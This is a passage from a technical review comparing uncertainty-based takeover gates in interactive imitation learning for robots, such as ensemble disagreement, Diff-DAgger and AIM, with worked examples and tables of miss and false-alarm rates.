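which is smallest at a = 0. Every member learns to steer almost straight, into the obstacle. Bootstrapping gives each member a slightly different mix of left and right examples, but with 100 examples the variance among members is only about 0.01. A gate with a threshold of 0.05 leaves the learner in control. *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025) describes this averaging as a frequent problem in conventional behavior cloning, and its own policy avoids it by producing several proposals and learning to select one.

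Calling the expert would prevent the crash but do little to correct the learner. If she always passed on the left from then on, the average would reach −0.8 only after 400 more examples, and if she kept alternating, it would stay near 0.

Each ensemble member may instead commit to one route. If three of five members steer left (−1) and two steer right (+1), their mean is −0.2 and their variance is 0.96, so the gate calls the expert even though the state is familiar. If each member picks a side at random, the probability that all five agree is 1/16. Otherwise the variance is at least 0.64, and the gate calls the expert every time the car reaches this obstacle.

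Whether the alarm is false depends on which action the robot executes. EnsembleDAgger's learner executes the average of the members' actions. Here that average is −0.2, and the car would hit the obstacle, so calling the expert is justified. If one member drove and the others were used only to measure disagreement, the car would pass safely and the call would be unnecessary.

Celemin and Kober (2023), in *Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback*, justify using disagreement with the mathematical result that disagreement can never exceed the members' average error, so high disagreement implies large errors. The result holds at the obstacle too. Compared with a demonstration that passes on the left, the two right-hand members each have a squared error of 4, and the average over all five is 1.6, which is above the disagreement of 0.96. But those two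 members would take the other safe route, which is not a mistake.

### Variance within and between members

Suppose each member predicts a normal distribution of actions, with mean μₖ and variance σₖ². If the robot picks a member at random and then draws an action from its distribution, the variance of that action is

total variance = (1/K) Σₖ σₖ² + (1/K) Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²

The average of the ensemble members' variances represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the members' means represents epistemic uncertainty, so a takeover gate should use the variance of the means.

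The table applies the formula to the obstacle.

| Members | Average of their own variances | Variance of their means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One normal distribution each, covering both routes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Committed to one route each, split 3 to 2 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Half the probability on each route | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three rows have the same demonstrations and nearly equal totals, but the type of policy determines how the total is split. For the committed members, the formula counts the expert's free choice of route as a lack of knowledge, even though a thousand more demonstrations of the same kind might not make the members agree.

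In the first row, the members have enough data and agree, so the second term is rightly zero, but their shared mean action steers the robot into the obstacle. If the robot executes the mean, a large first term is a useful sign that the mean may lie between two routes. The first term can also be large when the expert's steering varies around one good line, so it is a better reason to check the action than to request more data.

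Members trained on squared error don't provide the first term. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* points out that this loss determines the mean of a Gaussian policy but not its spread. The spread of the study's Beta policies does change with their mean, but each policy has a single peak, so when its mean is 0 its variance must be below 1/3, whereas the expert's is 1.

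### Mixture, diffusion and flow policies

Mixture policies, which combine several distributions, can put half the probability on each route and none in between, as in the last row of the table. Diffusion and flow policies can do the same. Any action they draw is safe, and the variance of their means is zero, so a gate using the exact means would correctly leave the policy in control.

When demonstrations show more than one right action, a member's mean action can be a poor summary of what it would do. Suppose going left is coded as −1 and going right as +1. If one member puts half its probability on each route and another always steers straight, both have a mean of 0, so the gate doesn't call the expert even though the second member would crash. If one member goes left 70% of the time and another 30%, their means are −0.4 and +0.4 and the variance is 0.16, so the gate could call the expert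 even though both would always pass safely.

Estimating the means also takes many samples. If the gate draws one action from each of five identical members with the 50–50 distribution, the variance across the five draws will average 0.8. Averaging n draws per member lowers this to 0.8/n, so reaching 0.01 takes 80 draws per member, or 400 in total, at every control step. Starting all members from the same noise removes this sampling variance only if they turn that noise into the same route.

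A gate can compare the probabilities that members assign to one chosen route, as Filos and colleagues do with driving plans, instead of comparing the members' mean actions. For the members that go left 70% and 30% of the time, the variance of the log probabilities of the left route is 0.18. If one member gives that route a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.001, the variance is 9.7. This separates harmless differences in preference from a member that has not learned the route, but members that commit to different routes would still cause alarms.

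In practice, these policies do not always preserve both routes. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) reports that cloned diffusion and flow policies often concentrate on a single action mode for each observation, and attributes this to how training datasets are constructed. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) finds that a standard diffusion policy can lose demonstrated modes during training even when the data are balanced across them. To prevent this, it changes how actions are paired with noise during training. Separately trained members could then learn different routes and produce the 3-to-2 split again.

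*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* uses an ensemble of diffusion policies to decide when to return control to a surgeon. In a simulator, the researchers dropped the needle, moved the camera and moved the artificial tissue. The policy corrected for these disturbances, and the ensemble's uncertainty could reveal unfamiliar situations. These tests change the scene, so they give little indication of how often the system would call a surgeon merely because needle insertions vary between demonstrations. The system also has a filter that keeps the robot's motion within manually set limits. Since the filter does not depend on the ensemble, it could stop some unsafe motions that all the ensemble members agree on.

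Diff-DAgger and similar methods derive their signal from a single diffusion policy and so do not compare members at all.

### Asking which goal the expert meant

*Learning Interactively to Resolve Ambiguity in Reference Frame Selection* (LIRA; Franzese, Celemin and Kober, 2020) addresses a different kind of ambiguity. In its example, a robot arm learns from one demonstration to reach for a cup standing on a coaster. If the cup and the coaster are later in different places, the demonstration does not show which of them the arm should reach for.

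1. LIRA lists the objects that could define the target of each movement. It removes unlikely ones with simple rules, e.g. that the arm must grasp an object before carrying it.
2. It calculates the target position that each remaining object implies in the new scene, and groups objects whose positions overlap.
3. If several groups remain, the arm moves toward the target of the largest one and asks for feedback.
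4. The person can answer right or wrong, push the arm toward the correct target, or move it there. LIRA then discards the objects that do not fit the answer.

The demonstration here is consistent, and a single answer from the expert settles the question. The uncertainty is epistemic, so asking the expert to take over is worth their time. An ensemble might detect this uncertainty too, if some members learned to follow the cup and others the coaster.

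In the user study, 12 engineering students taught an arm to stack three pairs of numbered boxes. The comparison system chose randomly among equally plausible targets and needed a complete new demonstration, about two minutes long, after each failure. With LIRA, a correction took about one second of contact. Teaching time fell by at least half, the arm never completed a wrong placement, and the students reported a lower workload on all six questions. Part of the benefit comes from the shorter corrections, but the study did not test them without ambiguity detection, so it is unclear how much each contributed. When LIRA prompts for a push, it treats no response as approval, so a distracted person could confirm a wrong target.

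*Interactive Learning of Sensor Policy Fusion* (Bootsma, Franzese and Kober, 2021) applies the idea to a wheeled robot with one policy for its camera and another for its laser scanner. A third policy learns to use both sensors. If this policy is uncertain, the robot checks the other two. If only one of them is confident, the robot follows it. If both are confident but propose conflicting actions, the robot slows down and prompts the person to take control.

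The simulated test used a 120-meter black line with 21 black obstacles on it. The camera could not distinguish obstacles from the line, and the scanner could not detect the line. Over five runs, the full method needed fewer human labels than either a version that always averaged the two policies or one that learned from the person alone. Its robot averaged 0.23 meters from the line, compared with 0.28 and 0.29 for the other two, though the ranges overlapped. Disagreement is informative because the two policies use different sensors, so they are less likely to share a blind spot than copies trained on the same images. The method assumes that each single-sensor policy's training data contain no contradictory actions.

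*PARTNR* (2022) looks for ambiguity within a single policy that predicts where to pick up and place objects. It checks whether the predictions have several distinct peaks and uses an adaptive gate. In the obstacle example, this kind of check would flag a policy that had correctly learned both routes.

### Separate alarms for missing and contradictory data

Celemin and Kober's method uses two signals to alert a human teacher, who then decides whether to intervene. The first is the variance of an ensemble, which indicates missing data. The second comes from an extra part of the network that predicts whether the policy's action will differ from the teacher's recorded answer. Celemin and Kober assume that the policy can eventually fit consistent answers, so they take any mistakes that remain on the training data as a sign that the teacher's answers contradict each other.

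The second signal would catch the crash that disagreement misses. A member that steers straight differs from every demonstration at the obstacle, so its predicted probability of a mistake approaches 1. For a member that commits to one route, the probability is about 0.5, so a threshold below that would cause permanent false alarms. Computing this probability requires a tolerance for how far apart two steering commands can be before they count as different. Celemin and Kober define one, but they tested the method only on discrete actions and acknowledge that it would need to be adapted for continuous ones.

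In simulations, a teacher program gave wrong feedback in 40% of its interventions, including those that followed an alert. The table shows final scores when the teacher only corrected actions. Higher scores are better.

| Game | HG-DAgger | With both alerts | With both alerts and silence as approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 107.6 | 129.3 | 188.7 |
| Skiing | −9,540 | −8,609 | −6,623 |
| Pong | 4.8 | 12.5 | 16.4 |
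| Enduro | 79.3 | 84.9 | 99.5 |

The last column adds a rule that stores the robot's action as correct if an alert lasts more than 1.3 seconds without an intervention. This rule contributed more than the alerts did in every game except Pong.

A user study separated the two signals. Fourteen people without a technical background each taught five versions of the system to play Skiing, spending ten minutes on each. An alert appeared as a smiley face next to the game.

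| Alerts | Final score | Corrections and evaluations given | Mental demand (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −15,387 | 14,473 | 68 |
| Missing data | −10,872 | 13,196 | 59 |
| Contradictory data | −8,554 | 12,049 | 45 |
| Both | −7,752 | 10,432 | 43 |

Alerts about contradictory data helped more than alerts about missing data, which seems to conflict with the advice to ignore aleatoric uncertainty. This is probably because teachers contradict themselves by mistake. If a teacher choosing between two actions picks the right one 60% of the time, the majority of 11 answers is right 75% of the time, so asking again helps. At the obstacle, both actions are right, so more answers won't show that one is better. The mistake predictor cannot distinguish these cases. It also reacts to states the policy has not finished learning, which may account for some of the improvement.

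### Timing and hand-overs between stages

People also vary in when they act. The reaction-time model that Celemin and Kober use has an average of 0.56 seconds and a standard deviation of about 0.4 seconds, or 8 steps at 20 steps per second. If an expert closes a gripper in response to a cue, there may be a window of similar length in which both open and closed are right. In that window, one ensemble member that disagrees with the rest raises the gripper's variance to 0.64, and waiting for five consecutive high scores would not filter this out. An expert who chooses when to close the gripper may be more or less consistent than the reaction-time model, and no one seems to have counted how many false takeover requests come from timing.

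Ensemble members can also disagree when a task moves from one stage to the next, because some may start the new stage earlier than others. The best evidence on these transitions comes from Heo and colleagues, who measured router entropy rather than ensemble disagreement. In their replays, the signal switched on at all 147 transitions on one shelf and at 136 of 143 on the other. Smoothing reduced these counts to 97 and 71. They then reduced them to 0 and 3 by suppressing requests for help when the router's weight was mostly on the current and next stages and the change settled within 1.5 seconds. They caution that these counts are not a false alarm rate, and some of the runs later failed.

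Needless requests at hand-overs can also make the learner worse. Heo and colleagues collected new data with and without the suppression rule, each time using about two minutes of human control per shelf. The learner trained with the rule completed the full sequence of movements in 100% and 98% of test runs on the two shelves, compared with 90% and 84% without it. Its collision rate was zero on both shelves, compared with 10% and 16%. The expert controls the rest of the run after taking over, so a request at a harmless hand-over prevents the learner from reaching later states where it needs correction. Heo and colleagues collected only one dataset per shelf with each version, so some of the difference may be chance.

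*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* gives a rough measure of how often demonstrations disagree. It sorts the expert's states and actions into ten clusters each, and calculates how often the most common action cluster occurs in each state cluster. The score is 1 if similar states always go with similar actions, and 0.1 if actions are random. An obstacle that the expert passes on the left half the time and on the right half the time would score 0.5. A task of rotating an object in a robot hand and a walking task scored lower than others. But a cluster can contain states that need different actions, so a low score may reflect coarse clusters rather than an expert with several good options.

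## How often dangerous states that look familiar go unflagged

When demonstrations show more than one right action for the same state, the gate mostly errs by calling the expert too often. Missed dangerous states are harder to notice than unnecessary calls, because nothing happens until the robot fails. A gate based on disagreement is prone to miss dangerous states that resemble the training data, because the ensemble members tend to agree there whether or not their action is safe.

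### Counting misses

A dangerous state is one from which the learner would fail if left alone. The miss rate per state is the share of dangerous states in which the disagreement score stays below the threshold. To measure it, engineers have to find out which states are dangerous, for example by restarting a simulator in each state and letting the learner finish. This is rarely practical with a real robot, so most published figures are miss rates per run, the share of failing runs in which the system didn't request the expert in time.

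The miss rates per state and per run can differ widely. If a run contains 30 dangerous steps before a collision and the score crosses the threshold only at the last one, the gate misses 97% of the dangerous states but still flags the run. An expert who needs half a second to react, or 10 steps at 20 steps per second, cannot prevent the collision, so the run should count as a miss.

A miss rate is also hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, the share of successful runs in which the gate calls the expert. Suppose 20 of 100 runs would fail, and the gate flags 16 of them along with 8 of the 80 successful runs. Its miss rate is 20% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. A gate that calls the expert in a random 80% of runs would have the same miss rate on average, but would raise 64 false alarms. Some studies therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failing runs flagged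 and the share of successful runs not flagged. The first gate has a balanced accuracy of 85%, and the random gate has 50%.

The expert gets more false alarms for each useful call when the learner rarely fails. If only 2 of 100 runs would fail, the gate in this example catches 1.6 of them on average and raises about 10 false alarms, or about six for every failure caught. Researchers usually test gates on learners that fail about half the time, so their tests show fewer false alarms per useful call than a good learner would produce.

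Engineers can trade missed failures against false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines a score for unfamiliar observations with a score for how scattered a policy's actions are, without using an ensemble. When the method required both scores to exceed their thresholds, it still predicted 91% of failures and raised far fewer false alarms than when either score was enough. The paper suggests accepting either score when the priority is to catch as many failures as possible, as early as possible, such as when a failure could endanger people or damage expensive equipment.

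### Why members agree in dangerous states

Some stages of a task are familiar but leave little room for error. Hoque and colleagues give the examples of moving an eating utensil close to a person's mouth and placing an object on a shelf without disturbing its neighbors. Menda and colleagues acknowledge such bottlenecks as an exception to their safety argument. The ensemble members usually agree closely in these states.

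Suppose the members' proposed positions for a spoon have a standard deviation of 10 mm above the table, where demonstrations differ, and 5 mm at the mouth, where they converge. Engineers set the threshold at 15 mm to avoid calling the expert needlessly above the table. If the spoon must be within 8 mm of the right position at the mouth, and the acting member's error also has a standard deviation of 5 mm, the spoon will miss the mouth in about 11% of attempts. The gate won't call the expert in any of them. A threshold low enough to catch these errors would call the expert almost everywhere above the table, where an error of 10 mm is harmless.

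The members can also learn the same mistake from the demonstrations. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) describes how a failed run can enter the training set as a good example when a robot's automatic success check wrongly passes it. Suppose 20 of 100 recorded insertions stop with the peg a few millimeters short of its final position. If each member trains on 100 demonstrations drawn at random with replacement, nearly every member gets between 12 and 28 faulty ones, counting repeats. With squared-error training, the members all learn to push a little less far than they should. An error common to all members cancels out of the disagreement score, as the formula for correlated errors shows.

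*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) found something similar in a robot that follows written instructions. The robot ran a single policy, rather than an ensemble, on several rewordings of the same instruction and executed the action closest to the others. This removed errors specific to one wording, but not the bias that all the rewordings shared. The robot did worse than when it used the wording from training.

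Finally, the input may lack the information that separates a safe situation from a dangerous one. The disagreement score depends only on what the members receive, so if two situations produce the same input, the gate calls the expert in both or in neither. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* tested how well detectors could find failures among simulated runs that the robot had recorded as successes. Detectors using data from the robot's joints found almost all the failures on a transfer task but only some on an insertion task, where reliable detection needed camera images. An ensemble that receives only joint positions could therefore get nearly the same input whether a peg is in its hole or resting on the rim, and adding members would not help. If one in ten such moments is a failure, calling the expert every time means nine false alarms for each failure caught.

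The policy may also lack information about what the expert wants. In the whiteboard test, the expert switched to a zigzag motion, but the EnsembleDAgger gate requested comparatively little help. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* hypothesizes that the demonstrations varied less while the sponge was touching the board than on the way there, so ensemble disagreement stayed low where the expert had changed the motion.

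A third kind of missing information is the recent past. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) shows a simulated robot trying to plug a charger into a socket while a gate based on five diffusion policies monitors it. The robot stopped making progress, but the gate never called the expert, who took over only when the 25-second time limit ran out. As in the cable-routing test, the policies received only the current observation. Their input hardly changed while the robot was stuck, which may be why they kept agreeing.

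*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) puts such cases in a separate category, where the policy consistently takes actions that do not solve the task. Its monitor detects erratic behavior from changes in the policy's actions over time, but uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress. Ensemble disagreement is likewise better suited to erratic failures than to consistent ones.

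### The audit of two pushing tasks

Heo and colleagues' evaluation of MoE-DAgger includes the most detailed count of an ensemble's misses. Its gate calls the expert when the smoothed router entropy described earlier stays high, except during normal hand-overs between phases. It also calls the expert when a hand-over has not settled after 1.5 seconds, or when the router favors an earlier phase for three steps in a row.

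The robot arm has to push a cube across a line on a shelf, withdraw and return to its starting position. Heo and colleagues trained one policy for a lower shelf and another for an upper shelf, each on 30 demonstrations. They then recorded 50 runs per shelf without human help. The policies failed in 29 runs on the lower shelf and 36 on the upper shelf, for a total of 65 failures and 35 successes.

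Heo and colleagues replayed these recordings through four gates. A live takeover would change the rest of a run, so replaying was the only way to test all the gates on identical situations. The first gate used disagreement among three policies, the second used disagreement among one policy's overlapping predictions, the third used router entropy without any knowledge of the phases, and the fourth used the full MoE-DAgger rule. For each gate and shelf, they adjusted the threshold until it flagged 25 of the 50 runs, without looking at which runs had failed.

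A flag on a failing run counted as timely only if it fell in a critical window that depended on the type of failure:

- For a collision, the flag had to come no later than the start of the collision, and in the same phase or the one before.
- If the arm never touched the cube, the flag had to come while the arm was entering the shelf or pushing.
- For a partial push, the flag had to come during the push or the withdrawal.

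Only the first flag in each run counted, because the expert would already have taken over before any later one. The paper reports results for the two shelves separately, and the totals below add them together.

| Gate | Failures flagged in time | Failures flagged at the wrong time | Failures not flagged | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 30 | 11 | 24 | 9 |
| Disagreement among overlapping predictions | 36 | 9 | 20 | 5 |
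| Router entropy without phases | 1 | 32 | 32 | 17 |
| MoE-DAgger | 40 | 8 | 17 | 2 |

Each gate could flag only 50 runs, so even a perfect gate would have left 15 of the 65 failures unflagged. The ensemble missed 35 failures (54%) if flags at the wrong time count as misses. Its false-alarm rate was 26%.

The ensemble did better than chance at identifying which runs would fail. Picking 25 runs per shelf at random would flag 32.5 failures and 17.5 successes on average, whereas the ensemble flagged 41 and 9, a difference of about 3.6 standard deviations. Router entropy flagged 33 failures, which would look respectable in a study that ignored timing. But it did no better than random selection and almost always fired too early, near the first hand-over between phases.

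The ensemble's results varied greatly with the type of failure. The table also includes a stricter setting in which each gate could flag only 15 runs per shelf. The totals for this setting were also calculated.

| Type of failure | Number | Flagged in time, 15 runs per shelf | Flagged in time, 25 runs per shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| No contact with the cube | 23 | 9 | 14 |
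| Partial push | 35 | 6 | 10 |

Seven collisions are too few to estimate the catch rate reliably. With 6 of 7 caught, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%.

Partial pushes were the most common failure and the one the ensemble detected least often. In a separate set of 50 runs per shelf, policies trained only on the demonstrations completed the full sequence of movements without a collision in 88% and 82% of runs on the two shelves, but pushed the cube over the line in only 52% and 48%. On average, the cube ended a little over a centimeter short. It seems plausible that all the ensemble members share the mistake of making the right movements but stopping a centimeter too early.

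Heo and colleagues did not test this explanation. None of the four gates flagged more than 12 of the 35 partial pushes in time, so the difficulty is not specific to ensembles. The cap of 25 flags may also have contributed. If missed contacts and collisions produce higher scores, they use up most of the flags before the gate gets to the partial pushes. The windows are also a limitation, because a flag inside one does not prove that the expert could have saved the run.

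### Success after retraining

Despite these misses, the ensemble gate collected useful training data. Heo and colleagues ran each method live, collected about two minutes of human control per shelf, and retrained the learner on the old and new data. They had set the thresholds on separate recordings so that the gates flagged about half the runs. The table shows how often the retrained learners pushed the cube over the line and completed the task without help, in 50 runs per shelf.

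| Data added to the demonstrations | Lower shelf | Upper shelf |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 48% |
| More full demonstrations | 58% | 46% |
| Takeovers at random moments, spread across phases | 62% | 60% |
| Takeovers when a watching operator saw a need | 72% | 68% |
| Takeovers from ensemble disagreement | 84% | 68% |
| Takeovers from disagreement among overlapping predictions | 82% | 72% |
| Takeovers from MoE-DAgger | 84% | 78% |

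Random takeovers also helped, so part of the ensemble's gain comes from collecting any data in states the learner reaches. On the lower shelf, the ensemble beat random takeovers by 22 percentage points, or about 2.6 standard errors. On the upper shelf, it beat them by 8 points, which could easily be chance. Each method collected only one dataset per shelf, so another round of collection could change the ranking.

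An imperfect gate can work this well because it does not need to catch every failure during data collection. If a failure does no damage, missing it results only in one failed run. The learner failed in more than half of its recorded runs, so a gate that caught fewer than half of the failures still flagged plenty of states worth correcting. Two minutes of human control added only about a quarter to the original data.

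A takeover also adds more to the training set than the correction that prompted it, because the expert controlled the rest of the run and all of that was included. If the gate triggered because the arm was about to miss the cube, she also demonstrated a complete push. This may explain how the ensemble gate helped fix partial pushes even though it rarely detected them. After retraining, the cube ended on average 1.8 cm past the line on the lower shelf and 0.4 cm past it on the upper shelf.

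The gate is still inadequate as a safety device. If a robot works among people after training, a collision the gate misses can injure someone, and collecting more data later does not undo the injury. The retrained learners had far fewer collisions, with none in 50 runs on the lower shelf and one in 50 on the upper, but they ran without a gate.

### Other measured miss rates

Apart from the MoE-DAgger audit, only three studies appear to have measured how often ensembles of cloned policies miss failing runs, two in manipulation and one in driving. The ThriftyDAgger ablations are indirect evidence because they count successful runs with an expert on call, not the failures each gate flagged. Tests of other signals have been larger. *Asking for Help* (Gokmen, Ho and Khansari, 2023) tested a learned failure predictor on more than 2,000 real runs of a robot opening latched doors. The predictor caught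 81% of the failures, and 86% of its alarms were correct.

Lee and colleagues trained diffusion policies on camera images in simulation until the policies succeeded in roughly half of their runs. They then recorded 100 runs per task without help and checked whether disagreement among five policies ever crossed a threshold during each run. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on the training data for most tasks, and at the 90th for pushing with two experts.

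| Task | Failing runs missed | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking a cube | 19% | 69% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, one expert | 0% | 89% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, two experts | 71% | 10% |
| Plugging in a charger | 78% | 73% |

The figures are calculated from the reported shares of failing runs that were flagged and successful runs that were not. In the first three rows, balanced accuracy is between 55% and 60%, not much better than random guessing. With one expert, the gate caught every failure in the pushing task because it flagged nearly every run.

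The plugging figures are much worse than chance, but they contain an error. The paper reports that 22% of failing runs were caught, 27% of successful runs were left alone, and overall accuracy was 37%. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the first two figures, so it has to lie between them.

The misses with two experts have a different cause from those described so far. One expert rotated the block clockwise and the other counterclockwise, so the policies disagreed widely even on the training data. Lee and colleagues suspect that this made the gate insensitive to unfamiliar states. A threshold set at a percentile of the training scores would have this effect, because the harmless disagreement about the direction of rotation raises the threshold for the whole task.

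These misses seem to have affected the training data. Given the same number of expert demonstrations, learners trained with the ensemble gate did worse than behavior cloning on the two tasks with high miss rates, pushing with two experts (59% against 71%) and plugging (37% against 49%). They did better on pushing with one expert (81% against 72%) and about the same on stacking. Each difference is less than two standard errors, but the pattern is plausible. If the gate never triggered, the expert took over at the time limit, so her demonstration started from whatever state the robot had reached, which a good policy might never visit.

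*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* tested a two-member ensemble as a failure detector on simulated tasks and a real arm, with changes such as different camera angles and new objects in the background. The alarm thresholds were set using 20 successful runs per task in simulation and 10 on the real robot. The detector raised no alarm on 81% of successful runs and had a balanced accuracy of 72%. If both averages cover the same tasks, it missed about 37% of the failures. A version of balanced accuracy that gives more credit for earlier alarms was only 60%.

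The score is the velocity difference described earlier, so the figures do not carry over directly to a gate based on action variance. The study also tests the effect of ensemble size, which is rare in work on failure detection. On the real robot, four members reached a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 73% for two, so some of the misses were probably due to having too few members rather than to mistakes the members shared. According to the paper, some scenes may look simple but be hard for the policy, for example because of complex contact between objects.

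The results for driving look much better. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) used recordings of a simulated car that follows a lane at up to 30 miles per hour and sometimes leaves the track. The 265 failures came from severe weather or darkness, from milder rain, fog and snow, and from deliberately faulty driving networks in sunshine. The ensembles had trained only on sunny driving, and their alarm thresholds came from normal sunny runs. The table shows the share of failures that an ensemble of five networks missed, by how far in advance it had to raise the alarm.

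| Cause of failure | 1 second before | 2 seconds before | 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather or darkness | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Milder weather | 0% | 3% | 30% |
| Faulty driving network | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Average | 0% | 3% | 16% |

Three seconds is about 40 meters at that speed. In earlier work in the same simulator, three seconds was long enough to avoid a failure, but one second may not be. The ensemble missed the most at three seconds in the mildly unfamiliar weather, as expected if its members agree more closely the more a scene resembles their training data. The miss rate there was 30% with either five or 50 networks. Some of these may not be real misses, because a car can still be driving normally three seconds before it leaves the track. In severe weather the ensemble missed nothing, but only about 42% of its alarms were correct.

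These rates are probably too optimistic for a takeover gate. Grewal and colleagues reported each method at the confidence level that worked best on these failures. They also used recordings from earlier work and retrained the driving network to build their ensembles, so the ensemble members were apparently not the networks that drove off the track. Competent networks can easily disagree about what to do after a faulty network has steered the car to the edge of the road. The ensemble members in a takeover gate are trained on the same demonstrations as the policy they monitor, so they are more likely to share its mistakes.

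## Ensemble disagreement compared with other takeover signals

Ensemble disagreement takes more training time, memory and computation than most other takeover signals because it needs several policies instead of one. Some of the other signals also measure how unfamiliar a state is. Others predict whether the expert would object to the learner's action, or detect when the task has stopped progressing.

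### Dropout in a single network

If engineers leave dropout on after training, the spread of a single network's repeated predictions can serve as the disagreement score. They train only one network, but each step still takes several passes through it. Menda and colleagues used this signal in DropoutDAgger, which preceded EnsembleDAgger. Uncertainty-aware data aggregation, a method for simulated driving, also uses dropout. In the eight-sample test described earlier, ensembles resembled the Gaussian process more closely than dropout did.

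In a larger comparison, the two signals did about equally well. *DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) proposes grouping a learner's failures by type before choosing which one the expert should correct, and uses existing gates as baselines. The comparison covers five simulated tasks: crossing a small grid with obstacles, pushing a T-shaped block, lifting a cube, wiping dirt off a surface and opening a door. For each task, one learner received exact positions and another received images. The learners started with success rates of 43–67%. Each gate then collected 20 demonstrations, and the learner trained again from scratch after each one.

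Averaged over the ten settings, the final success rate was 88.5% with EnsembleDAgger and 88.3% with dropout. The ensemble did better in seven settings, but the largest gap in either direction was 3.7 percentage points, about one standard error. These results give no reason to train separate networks instead of using dropout.

They also suggest that neither gate chose its demonstrations especially well. In a control on three settings, the expert corrected a randomly chosen failed run in each round.

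| Setting | EnsembleDAgger | Correcting random failures |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, from images | 88.8% | 89.1% |
| Pushing, from positions | 85.9% | 82.3% |
| Door, from images | 83.0% | 80.0% |

The ensemble leads on the last two rows by no more than 1.5 of its own standard errors. The control does have information that a gate lacks, since it picks from runs that have already failed.

### Novelty of the observation

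RND-DAgger measures how novel a state is without comparing actions. It trains a small network on the states already in the data to reproduce the output of a second network, whose random weights never change. The trained network predicts the random one well on those states and badly elsewhere, so the prediction error is the novelty score. The method needs these two networks in addition to the policy, but no ensemble.

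LogpZO scores observations with a flow model that, according to Li and colleagues, learns to map familiar observations to a standard normal distribution. The further an observation is mapped from the center of that distribution, the higher its score.

Novelty scores ignore the learner's action, so they don't rise just because the expert sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. A new poster on the wall might raise them, even if it didn't change the learner's action. The poster would increase ensemble disagreement only if it affected the members' actions differently. But a novelty score stays low when the learner acts wrongly in familiar surroundings, where an ensemble might disagree.

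Cai and colleagues criticize RND-DAgger for needing settings tuned to each task. They did not test it, and neither did Li and colleagues or Khanal and colleagues, so their experiments don't show how it compares with an ensemble. Li and colleagues' comparison, described below, does include logpZO, whose model needs retraining whenever the policy changes.

### A diffusion policy's denoising loss

A diffusion policy learns by adding noise to the expert's actions and predicting the noise. During a run, Lee and colleagues' Diff-DAgger does the same with the learner's proposed action. A large prediction error, or denoising loss, means that the observation and action together are unlike the training data. Diff-DAgger calls the expert when the loss stays above a set quantile of the losses on the training data for several steps in a row.

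The gate uses the policy's own loss as its signal, so it needs no additional training, only a few more passes through the network. This signal also works when demonstrations contain more than one right action. If the expert sometimes passed an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, either route should have a low loss, whereas ensemble members that had learned different routes would disagree. But a wrong action learned from faulty demonstrations can also have a low loss.

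Khanal and colleagues compared Diff-DAgger, which uses the denoising loss, with EnsembleDAgger in the eight settings that used diffusion policies. The average success rate was 92.3% for Diff-DAgger and 88.8% for EnsembleDAgger, which did not have a higher rate in any setting. The gap was largest in pushing from exact positions, at 94.1% against 85.9%, or about 2.5 standard errors. No other gap exceeded two standard errors. The expert in the pushing task rotated the block in only one direction, so a choice between clockwise and counterclockwise rotation cannot explain the result there.

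On real robots, Diff-DAgger's denoising loss had no clear advantage over the ThriftyDAgger gate. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision-language-action model on four tasks, such as stacking blocks and taking bread from a toaster. The model initially succeeded in 39 of 80 test runs. After two rounds of corrections, it succeeded in 42 with ThriftyDAgger and 44 with Diff-DAgger.

### A learned imitation of human intervention

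AIM, the gate that Cai and colleagues propose, predicts when a watching expert would step in. It trains a network to assign a value to each state-action pair. In states where the expert has acted, AIM labels her action −1 and labels the learner's action +1 if the two differ by more than a set amount. So far, AIM resembles SafeDAgger's safety policy.

A second part of the training passes these values back to earlier states. It pulls each value toward γ times the highest value available in the next state, where γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps before one with a value of 1 would have a value of about 0.90. The gate can therefore call the expert before the mistake happens. The method needs one extra network, and the expert has to watch the first one or two runs to provide the initial labels.

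Cai and colleagues argue that calls to the expert become rarer as the learner improves, because fewer of its actions get the label +1. But AIM sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of the current values in states where the learner acted, so a fixed share of the stored states always lies above it, as in ThriftyDAgger. Calls can become rarer only if the learner's new states have lower values than the stored ones.

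Cai and colleagues used trained networks as experts, gave each gate a budget of 2,000 steps under the expert's control, and trained five learners with each method. In a driving simulator, the best saved versions succeeded on 82% of test routes with AIM, 60% with EnsembleDAgger and 58% with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 84% for the expert. In a grid of four rooms, where the learner has to find and open doors, AIM reached 63% with only about 400 expert actions, while the two ensemble gates reached 38% and 42% with 2,000.

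AIM's advantage in driving seems to come from anticipating the learner's later discrepancies. In an ablation without the part that passes values back in time, AIM's success rate fell to 57%, slightly below EnsembleDAgger's, which suggests that predicting only the current discrepancy was no better than measuring disagreement.

Cai and colleagues also show a driving example in which the car ahead suddenly turns right. The expert considered a takeover necessary, but the ensemble's variance stayed below its threshold. Later, the variance triggered a request on a curve that the improved learner could handle. This is only an illustration, but more systematic measurements are consistent with it. In states that required a sharp turn or hard braking, AIM's learner deviated from the expert less often during training than the learners with ensemble gates.

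### Visual task progress

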